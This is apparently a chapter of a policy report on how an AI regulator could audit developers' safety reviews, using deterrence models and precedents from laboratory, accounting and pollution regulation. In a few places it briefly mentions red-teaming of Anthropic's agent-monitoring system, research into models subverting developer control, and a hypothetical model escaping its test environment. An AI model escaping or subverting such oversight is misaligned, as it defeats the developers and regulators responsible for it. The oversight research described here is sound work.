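An audit can also go out of date quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of the company's decision-making. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and lose their value fastest. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and stay valid longest. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that developers released a major model about every 110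 days, so a four-month audit might end after the model it examined had been replaced. The auditor's findings about how the company plans tests and approves releases would still apply to the next model.

### The Industrial Bio-Test scandal

Drug and pesticide regulators faced sham safety tests fifty years ago. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, ran more than a third of the toxicology tests in the United States by common estimates. Manufacturers sent the results to regulators, who rarely checked the underlying data. In 1976, Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration, noticed inconsistencies in the data from a rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen. Inspectors then visited the laboratory and found that staff had invented data and replaced animals that died during studies with new ones. Some records marked animals "TBD", for "too badly decomposed", because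 nobody had examined them in time.

Government reviewers eventually audited more than 800 of the company's studies and judged about seven in ten invalid. A jury convicted three former company officials of fraud in 1983. By then many of the products had been on sale for years, and manufacturers had to repeat the tests.

The Food and Drug Administration responded with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in 1979. A laboratory has to write its study plan in advance, keep the raw data, and employ a quality assurance unit independent of the people running the study. Government inspectors visit, compare final reports with the raw data, and can disqualify a laboratory. The record checks in the table depend on rules like these, because without them a company could discard the logs that an auditor needs to compare with its report. Before its first audit, an AI regulator will need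 a similar rule requiring developers to keep their plans and logs.

Good Laboratory Practice rules did not end fraud. In 1994, the owner of Craven Laboratories in Texas pleaded guilty over falsified pesticide residue tests, years after inspections had begun. The rules also do little about weak tests. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) objected that regulators had relied on studies of the chemical bisphenol A that followed the rules but used methods too insensitive to find the suspected harm. An AI regulator that checks only records would also miss tests that are too weak to find harm.

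### How much assurance an audit can give

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how far an auditor depends on the company's honesty.

A level 1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests one system from outside, reads a limited set of documents and mostly believes what the company says. This can reveal a dangerous ability that standard tests detect, or a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents, but not intentional concealment, so it is of little use against a deliberate sham.

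A Level 2 audit takes months and costs about $1 million or more. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its decision records, interview staff from several departments and confirm that the model they examine is the one in use. They can catch carelessness, hand-picked results and departures from policy in the areas they sample. They may miss problems outside those areas, secret models and sophisticated fraud. The seven steps above are roughly equivalent to a Level 2 audit.

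The two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. At level 3, auditors stay for years, see everything and can examine any decision, which should expose most concealment. Level 4 adds tamper-evident records, checks of the computing hardware, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. It is meant to work even against a company actively trying to deceive several teams of auditors. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were very unsure of both dates. In the meantime, they recommended level 1 for all developers of advanced models and level 2 for the leading ones.

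These estimates are for private auditors whom the company has agreed to admit. A regulator with legal powers should find more at the same level, because it can demand documents and punish people who lie to it. It can also draw conclusions from a refusal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst about anything a company withholds without a good reason, as financial auditors already do in some cases.

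### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to March, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. They compare embedded evaluators to the inspectors who work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

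Anthropic announced a larger arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

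Even narrow redactions can remove most of the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project, METR could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a list of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but still can't check the reasoning.

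OpenAI's assessors work under tighter terms. On 16 November, the company named four of them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its assessment. For six weeks, Transluce staff approved by OpenAI will examine the quality of the company's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI staff use. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

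Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo can publish what they learn from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, and none of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

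By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope of the work. Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, fear that Apollo will not be able to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

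In most of this work, assessors study how models behave rather than audit developers' safety reviews. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports and Transluce's examination of OpenAI's tests are much closer to review audits.

A regulator could still save a lot of effort by starting from an assessor's work, provided it can obtain the unredacted report. Trade secrets are a reason to keep evidence from competitors, but a regulator can receive it in confidence. It could also require the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend: continuous access equal to that of employees who do similar work, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and redactions for sensitive information only, with the evaluator stating whether they affect its conclusions. (The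 auditors that developers have promised to hire under an agreement with the White House come up in a later section.)

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but other evaluators do. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Under several current proposals for private oversight, developers would also choose and pay the organisations that certify them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises this conflict of interest and proposes that developers buy liability insurance instead, so that the insurers judging the risk would lose money if they got it wrong.

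The best evidence on the problem comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The experiment changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. In that half, the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

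Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which suggests that the auditors had not measured anything. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

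The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. An AI regulator could copy most of them by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning them itself, paying them from a levy on developers, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult while few people are qualified and many of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The repeat checks would also be less decisive, because two experts may honestly disagree about whether a test was hard enough, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers.

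### Inspecting the auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, as a permanent check on the audits of companies listed in the United States. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the board's inspectors re-examine a selection of the audits. They visit audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

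In 39 per cent of the audits the inspectors examined in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 per cent the year before. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. An opinion based on too little evidence may still be correct, so the accounts in these audits were not necessarily false. The rates probably also overstate the problem across all audits, because the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones.

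Studies suggest that the system helps. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, if their countries admitted the board's inspectors. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, as they would if they trusted the figures more. Neither study measured fraud directly, and better auditing may not be the only cause of these results.

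Inspection plans must also stay secret. Employees of the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and staff went back to improve those files. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation of the same trick, a company that knows which of its twelve reports an auditor will check tells the truth in those and exaggerates in the rest, so the audits find nothing. Choosing reports at random doesn't help if the company sees the schedule, but the trick stops working once the schedule is private. An AI regulator should therefore announce its audit rate, to deter exaggeration, but keep secret which reviews it will check.

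Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors. A small regulator could start more simply by having one of its own staff redo part of a few audits each year.

### Adding mistakes to the calculation

Let *d* be the probability that an audit catches a sham, and *e* the probability that it wrongly condemns a genuine review. A developer that does a genuine review now pays g for it and also expects to lose a e F_s through mistakes. A sham costs s + a d F_s, and skipping the review still costs q F_n. The developer does a genuine review only if g is below both of these amounts:

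q F_n − a e F_s

s + a (d − e) F_s

The smaller amount is the deterrence threshold. If audits condemned genuine and sham reviews equally often (d = e), they would give developers no additional reason to choose a genuine review over a sham, however many audits the regulator did.

As before, the best split makes the two amounts equal. The term for wrongful findings is the same in both, so it drops out and leaves

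q F_n = s + a d F_s

With the budget B = k_q q + k_a a, the best rates are

q = (B d F_s + k_a s) / (k_q d F_s + k_a F_n)

a = (B F_n − k_q s) / (k_q d F_s + k_a F_n)

The split between investigations and audits therefore depends on how many shams the audits catch, but not on how many genuine reviews they wrongly judge to be shams. These wrongful findings lower the threshold, and the regulator can't correct that by moving staff between the two.

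In the running example, suppose that audits catch half of all shams and condemn one genuine review in twenty, so d = 0.5 and e = 0.05. Then, with money in millions,

q = (0.6 × 0.5 × 10 + 1) / (3 × 0.5 × 10 + 10) = 4/25 = 0.16

a = (0.6 × 10 − 3) / (3 × 0.5 × 10 + 10) = 3/25 = 0.12

The threshold is $1.54 million (0.16 × 10 − 0.12 × 0.05 × 10), compared with $1.75 million for perfect audits. Missed shams account for $150,000 of the difference and wrongful findings for the other $60,000. Audits now take 20 per cent of the effort instead of 12.5 per cent, because the regulator has to do more of them to keep faking as expensive as skipping. If it kept the old split, the threshold would fall to $1.34 million.

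| Type of audit | Shams caught (d) | Genuine reviews condemned (e) | Effort per unit of audit rate (k_a) | Investigation rate | Audit rate | Share of effort on audits | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | $1.75m |
| Weak | 50% | 5% | 1 | 16% | 12% | 20% | $1.54m |
| Weak, with a lower standard of proof | 60% | 15% | 1 | 16.4% | 10.7% | 17.9% | $1.48m |
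| Deep | 90% | 2% | 2 | 15.7% | 6.4% | 21.3% | $1.56m |
| Weak, with a second look | 45% | 1% | 1.1 | 15.5% | 12.2% | 22.4% | $1.54m |

A regulator that is missing shams may want to condemn reviews on weaker evidence. In the third row, this catches more shams but deters less, because honest developers also face a real risk of punishment. Doing fewer, deeper audits works slightly better than doing many weak ones. A deep audit takes twice the effort and catches less than twice as many shams, but it wrongly condemns fewer careful developers.

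In the last row, a second team re-examines every review that the first team condemns before the regulator imposes a penalty. Each re-examination takes twice as long as the original audit, but when most reviews are genuine the first team condemns only about one in twenty, so the average effort per audit rises by just a tenth. If the second team clears four-fifths of the innocent developers and, by mistake, a tenth of the guilty ones, deterrence barely changes, and a careful developer that is audited has a 1 per cent chance of a penalty instead of 5 per cent.

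A regulator will not know d and e at first. It can estimate d by having colleagues build a few convincing shams and mixing them into the auditors' work. Second looks and appeals give some idea of e. Both numbers are likely to differ between types of sham, and developers can switch to the type auditors are least likely to catch. Suppose that auditors check only records, catch every invented test, and never notice a test that was too easy. If a developer can buy a set of easy tests for $1.2 million, the threshold cannot exceed $1.2 million, however many audits the regulator does and however well they seem to go. The relevant value of d is therefore the one for the sham a developer would actually choose. To raise it, the regulator doesn't have to take all seven steps in every audit, but it has to take the expensive ones often enough, and without warning, that every type of sham risks being caught.

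## How to choose which developers to investigate and which reviews to audit

The best split determines how many investigations and audits a regulator does, but not which developers and reviews it picks. If forty reviews are on file, the audit rate of 7.5 per cent in the worked example means three audits a year. The regulator can choose the three at random, pick the ones that look riskiest, or follow tips.

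The choice affects deterrence because each developer responds to its own chance of an audit, not to the average. If developers are alike, equal rates deter best. Suppose instead that the regulator audits half of the developers at 15 per cent and never audits the others, and both halves know it. The average is still 7.5 per cent, but a developer in the unaudited half can now submit a $1 million sham review with no risk of an audit, so its threshold falls from $1.75 million to $1 million. The threshold for the other half stays at $1.75 million, because skipping the review costs no more than before.

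Unequal rates work better than equal ones if the regulator knows which developers are most tempted to cheat. Suppose it knows which half of the developers can do a genuine review for $1.2 million. It can deter that half from cheating with an investigation rate of 12 per cent and an audit rate of 2 per cent. The effort saved lets it investigate the other half at a rate of 23 per cent and audit them at 13 per cent, which raises their threshold to $2.3 million. In practice, a regulator sees only signs of temptation, and developers can change many of these signs.

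### What random audits can measure

A regulator needs no information to select at random, and a developer can't lower its chances of being selected by making its review look better. Random audits also show how common sham reviews are. If auditors pick the three most suspicious reviews out of forty and find that two are shams, they know very little about the other 37.

The table gives the chance that random audits find at least one sham among forty reviews, if an audit never misses one.

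| Shams among 40 reviews | 3 audits | 5 audits | 10 audits | 20 audits | Audits needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (5%) | 15% | 24% | 44% | 76% | 27 |
| 4 (10%) | 28% | 43% | 70% | 95% | 17 |
| 10 (25%) | 59% | 78% | 96% | over 99% | 8 |

Each figure is 1 minus the chance that every audit picks a genuine review. For three audits and four shams, that is

1 − (36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38) = 0.28

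If four of forty reviews are shams, a regulator that audits three at random each year will usually find none. Three clean audits are therefore weak evidence that shams are rare. Even if 24 of the forty were shams, three random audits would have about a 6 per cent chance of selecting none of them. If auditors recognise only half of the shams they examine, ten audits have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of four shams, compared with 70 per cent if they recognise every one.

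The regulator could combine several years of results, though developers' habits may change in the meantime. It could also do short checks on many reviews. By the rough guesses in the previous section, a full audit of one type of hazard takes 21 weeks, but confirming which model the developer tested and checking the dates takes two weeks. In the time two full audits take, one specialist could do both checks on 21 reviews. This would show only how common the crudest shams are, but a regulator that found several of them would know that it needed more auditors.

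### Random and targeted inspections compared

Random inspections can themselves reduce harm. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had selected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Inspections cut injury rates by 9.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 18 per cent) and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The inspected companies showed no sign of losing jobs or sales, or of being more likely to close.

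Extra random inspections achieved much less in Gujarat, the Indian state where the experiment with private auditors also took place. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Some plants moved from just above the legal limit to just below it, but the extra visits did not uncover more of the worst polluters.

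The regulator already knew roughly which plants those were. When it chose where to inspect, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a model they fitted to the experiment, which did not test extra inspections chosen by the regulator.

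The regulator in Gujarat also punished only extreme violations. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the researchers, explains that an average plant would escape a penalty even if inspectors came every day. Random visits could hardly deter such plants. An AI regulator that penalised every sham review it found would get more from random audits than Gujarat's regulator did. In its first years, it would also lack the experience that made the Gujarat inspectors' own choices of which plants to visit so valuable.

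A regulator can also draw the wrong lessons from experience. From 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with high injury rates each year. Many of its local offices could not inspect every workplace on their list, so software picked a random subset. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used these random choices to measure the effect of inspections. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent.

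They then used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection. With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where it could expect inspections to reduce injuries most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade they studied.

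*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the three researchers' article in The Regulatory Review, gives two reasons why OSHA's lists did worse. A workplace with many past injuries may not be especially dangerous today, and a dangerous workplace may not improve after an inspection.

An AI regulator can't copy the method, because the algorithms learned from thousands of workplaces and the regulator may have only forty reviews. It can still choose by the same criterion, which is whether an audit would change what a developer does. In the running example, a developer that would have to pay $20 million for a genuine review will cheat at any audit rate, while one that would have to pay $2 million might not. Deterrence is therefore not a reason to investigate the first developer, but there may be other good reasons, such as a hazardous model already in use.

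### How developers can game a predictable rule

Suppose the regulator always audits the three reviews with the shortest testing periods. Once developers learn this, anyone filing a sham will report a long testing period and have no chance of being audited. A sham then costs only the $1 million needed to produce it, and the threshold falls to $1 million. The regulator may not notice the loss, since it still does three audits a year.

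Random audits limit the damage. With forty reviews on file, each random audit raises every developer's audit rate by 2.5 percentage points, which adds $250,000 to the expected cost of a sham review. A developer that avoids every warning sign still faces an expected cost of $1.25 million if one of the three audits is random, and $1.75 million if all three are.

Firms do not always game the figures used to select them. If employers had been under-reporting injuries to stay off OSHA's lists, injury rates would have bunched just below the cut-offs, but Johnson and colleagues found no bunching. Employers could not easily predict the cut-offs, which usually changed from year to year and applied to injury rates from two years earlier. OSHA also checked a random sample of employers' reports against their injury logs, with large fines for inaccurate figures. Each year it added to its lists some workplaces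 that had not responded to its survey or had reported suspiciously few injuries.

But a rule that nobody can predict may not deter anyone either. OSHA was about 31 percentage points more likely to inspect a workplace just above the main cut-off than one just below it. The inspections made workplaces safer, but the threat of inspection apparently had no such effect, because among workplaces that inspectors never reached, those just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below it. Employers may not have known that their risk of inspection had gone up, since OSHA did not tell them they were on a list until an inspector arrived. The deterrence threshold depends entirely on the threat, so an AI regulator has to make sure that developers know about it, by publishing its audit rates while keeping secret which reviews it will audit.

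Targeting can also penalize developers for reporting honestly. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* says that selecting workplaces by injury rate alone leads inspectors to many compliant firms and misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately. The danger is at least as great with safety reviews. If auditors choose reviews that report alarming results, a developer can avoid an audit by filing a sham review that reports none.

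### Following tips

Tips can point to a sham review that looks perfect on paper. Suppose four of the forty reviews are shams, and an employee reports one of them. Two of the 36 genuine reviews also attract complaints, perhaps from a rival or from staff who misunderstood a test. If the regulator audits all three, one audit in three finds a sham, compared with an average of one in ten for random audits.

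The effect on deterrence can be even larger. If a developer thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that an employee will report a sham and an audit will follow, the expected cost of the sham is $1 million + 0.25 × $10 million = $3.5 million. If the three audits were chosen at random instead, the expected cost would be half that.

But developers can lower the chance of a tip by letting only a few loyal managers know about the sham. If that chance drops to 5 per cent, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million. A regulator that relies on tips alone therefore deters large companies, where many people see the test results, better than small ones. It also can't treat a lack of tips as a good sign, because staff may be afraid to speak or may not know whom to tell. The regulator can return any audits it doesn't use on tips to the random draw.

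Tips probably matter even more for investigations, since a developer without a review has no file for the regulator to read. The regulator can also create its own leads by writing to every developer with nothing on file to ask whether it did a review. Letters take little effort, and the regulator can then investigate only those developers that refuse to answer or give an answer that makes no sense.

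### Watching past offenders more closely

Regulators often can't impose fines large enough to make compliance worthwhile, but companies frequently comply anyway. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it observed, and when it did, the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers an explanation that regulators can also use to choose whom to inspect.

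In Harrington's scheme, the regulator keeps two lists. It rarely inspects companies on the ordinary list. If it catches one breaking the rules, it moves the company to a watch list, where inspections are more frequent and fines may be higher. A company returns to the ordinary list by passing an inspection, which gives companies on the watch list an extra reason to comply.

To see how much this can add, suppose every developer always files a review, so that only audits matter. If the regulator audits all of them at the same rate of 7.5 per cent and the penalty for a sham review is $10 million, the expected penalty for faking is $750,000 a year. Any developer that saves more than that each year by faking its reviews will fake every one.

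Now suppose the regulator audits the ordinary list at 5 per cent and the watch list at 15 per cent. A developer that saves $2 million a year has three plausible strategies:

- If it fakes every review, it ends up on the watch list for good and expects to pay 0.15 × $10 million = $1.5 million a year.
- If it never fakes, it gives up the whole $2 million a year.
- If it fakes on the ordinary list and does genuine reviews on the watch list, it spends three-quarters of its time on the ordinary list. Its average cost is 0.75 × $0.5 million + 0.25 × $2 million = $875,000 a year.

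Mixing costs this developer the least, so it does a genuine review a quarter of the time, whereas it would never do one under a single audit rate. Any developer that saves between $500,000 and $4.5 million also does a genuine review a quarter of the time. If developers' savings are spread evenly from zero to $4.5 million, the share of genuine reviews rises from one in six to one in three, and the regulator does slightly fewer audits.

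That is a large gain from the same fines, but most of these developers' reviews are still shams, which is still dangerous if one sham can hide a catastrophic hazard. Also, at an audit rate of 5 per cent, a developer that fakes every review stays on the ordinary list for twenty years on average, so impatient companies may ignore the distant reward for good behaviour. If a developer values each year's money 10 per cent less than the previous year's, the upper limit falls from $4.5 million to about $2.4 million.

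Other researchers have questioned how far the theory holds. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known, and may not hold otherwise. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, ran a laboratory experiment in which people played companies moving between the two groups. The players' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which the researchers attributed to people's limited ability to calculate.

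The scheme has another problem when there are few developers. Suppose there are eight, and the regulator can do one audit a year. If one developer is on the watch list with an audit rate of 50 per cent, the other seven share the remaining half and face a rate of about 7 per cent each. If a second developer joins the list at the same rate, nothing is left for the other six, who can fake their reviews without risking an audit until someone leaves the list. In a large industry these swings average out, but in a small one each developer can work out its own risk from news about its rivals.

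The regulator could avoid this by making developers on the watch list pay for their own extra audits, if it could hire enough qualified people to do them. It would also need a fair way to start, because no developer has a record when a law first takes effect, and with so few audits most will not have one for years. A wrongful finding would also do more damage, because a careful developer would pay the penalty and then spend years on the watch list.

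### Developers that report their own violations

A regulator could also be more lenient with developers that admit to violations. Under a policy the EPA introduced in 1995, a company that finds a violation through regular self-audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It still has to pay back what it gained by breaking the rules.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that companies reported under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the self-reported violations but only 17 per cent of the others. The average fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 for a self-reported violation and $17,800 for one in an ordinary administrative case. In one batch of 600 self-reported violations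 that the EPA publicised, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

Pfaff and Sanchirico speculated that some companies were reporting trivial violations to distract the EPA from serious ones. They could not prove it, and they offered a duller explanation that fits as well. If the policy waives a share *x* of the fine, and the EPA has a chance *p* of finding the violation anyway, a company saves money by confessing only if

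x > 1 − p

GTE's punitive fine would have been $2.38 million, about 98 per cent of the total penalty, so confessing made financial sense as long as GTE thought its chance of being caught was above about 2 per cent. A company that has saved a lot of money by not installing pollution controls would have to give most of it back if it confessed, so it keeps quiet. An AI developer whose sham review let it launch months early would also keep quiet if confessing meant handing over the profits from those months.

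Companies that report their own violations may still be better behaved than the rest. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that had disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. Those companies later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests they had earned the lighter treatment. But in a 2008 working paper on the same question, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects only among facilities with clean records. Facilities with a history of problems showed no such improvement after they promised to police themselves.

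These findings are compatible, because a company can confess to small things and also be well run. They support somewhat less scrutiny of AI developers that disclose problems, provided an earlier audit has found their reviews genuine. Admitting to late paperwork reveals little about whether a developer's tests could find a serious hazard. Even a developer with a good record should stay in the random draw for audits, because otherwise it could avoid them entirely by confessing to a few minor problems.

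### Warning signals for AI developers

Nobody has yet tested which signals best predict a sham safety review. The table lists five plausible ones.

| Signal | What it may point to | Innocent explanation | How easily a developer can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment | Tests that missed or ignored the hazard | An honest review that missed it | Easily inside the company, hardly at all once outsiders are hurt |
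| A report from a whistleblower | Invented tests or suppressed findings | A misunderstanding or a grudge | Only by letting few people know |
| A release very soon after the review | Results that came too late to affect the decision | Tests that found nothing to fix | By backdating the review |
| An unexplained change to a safety framework | A commitment the developer was about to break | Better methods or clearer wording | Hardly at all, if the regulator keeps old versions |
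| An unusually clean review | Tests that were too easy | A safe model | By admitting a few modest weaknesses |

Incidents and whistleblower reports deserve the most weight because developers have the least control over them. A quick release is a stronger warning sign when the developer usually takes longer, or when the review reported a problem that nobody could have fixed in the time available.

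Changes to safety frameworks are the only signal with good data behind it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat if a developer doesn't list its changes.

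Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens.

The study traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, and checked whether each developer's own account of a revision described what had changed. Eight of the revisions came with such an account. In those eight, Zhu counted 392 changes to what the developer had promised. The accounts did not clearly identify 64 per cent of these changes, and did not mention 30 per cent even in general terms. The other four revisions, all by xAI, came with no account.

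Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where there was an account of the changes, it did not clearly identify 70 per cent of these, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

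Zhu warns that silence is not evidence of intent, since the people who write the accounts may be keener to describe what they have added. The coding also involved judgement, and AI models did much of it. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. On a test sample, two further AI models agreed with Zhu 94 per cent of the time on whether an account pointed to a change, but only 76 per cent when they also had to decide whether it did so clearly.

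Unexplained changes to a developer's safety framework are too common to be a good warning sign. In seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, more than half of the changes were not clearly identified, so a regulator that flagged every developer with unexplained changes would flag nearly all of them. It would do better to look for a narrower pattern, such as a developer quietly dropping a test or a numerical threshold shortly before releasing a model that might have failed it. Checking for this takes little effort, because developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office each new version of their framework within five business days, and the Office can compare the versions. It should keep its own copies, because Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a published file without giving it a new version label.

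The regulator can use signals like these to weight a lottery. Suppose ten of the forty reviews carry a warning signal. The regulator draws one of its three audits from all forty with equal chances. For each of the other two, a review with a signal gets four tickets and a review without one gets a single ticket. A review with a signal then has about a 14 per cent chance of an audit, and a sham review with a signal has an expected cost to the developer of about $2.4 million. A review without a signal has about a 5.4 per cent chance. A developer that has learned to avoid every signal therefore still faces an expected cost of about $1.54 million for a sham review, compared with $1 million under a fixed rule that it could evade completely.

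The lottery also lets the regulator estimate how common sham reviews are, because it knows each review's chance of selection. Each sham found among the reviews without a signal counts as about 19 shams in the estimate, and each one found among those with a signal counts as about seven. With three audits a year, the estimate will be very rough for a long time.

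## How the split fails in practice and how that shows

### When many developers offend at once

The baseline assumes the regulator sets the investigation rate. In practice, the regulator sets the number of staff, and the rate also depends on how many developers they have to pursue. Deterrence researchers call the resulting problem enforcement swamping.

Suppose the six-person regulator in the running example watches 40 developers. An investigation takes three-quarters of a person's working year and an audit takes a quarter, so the staff can do eight investigations a year, 24 audits, or a mix of the two. The regulator can see which developers have filed nothing, but it has to investigate before it can impose a penalty. It moves staff to wherever there are cases.

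If all forty developers file something, there is nobody to investigate, so all six people can audit. The audit rate is then 60 per cent, and a sham costs a developer $7 million, as it did under a filing duty. A developer that filed nothing would be the only one, so the regulator would certainly investigate it and it would lose $10 million. Because that is more than a sham costs, nobody skips the review, and all six people remain free to audit. The threshold is $7 million.

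If nearly all forty developers file nothing, the same six people can investigate only one in five, so skipping a review costs a developer 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million on average. A developer gains nothing by switching to a sham review if the regulator audits more than a tenth of the reviews on file, which takes very little effort when there are so few. The threshold is therefore about $2 million, and developers whose reviews cost more continue to skip them. Because there are so many of these developers, each is unlikely to be investigated.

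The table shows how the risk changes with the number of offenders when all six people investigate.

| Developers without a review | Share investigated | Expected cost of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | $2m |
| 20 | 40% | $4m |
| 10 | 80% | $8m |
| 8 or fewer | 100% | $10m |

A developer whose genuine review costs $5 million is better off skipping it if more than 16 developers are skipping theirs, and doing it if fewer are. Suppose developers' costs are spread evenly between zero and $10 million. In the good outcome, developers comply if their review costs less than $7 million, so 70 per cent comply. In the bad outcome, the threshold is $2.5 million and 25 per cent comply. Both thresholds are higher than the baseline's $1.75 million, because the baseline keeps staff in each job even when they have no cases.

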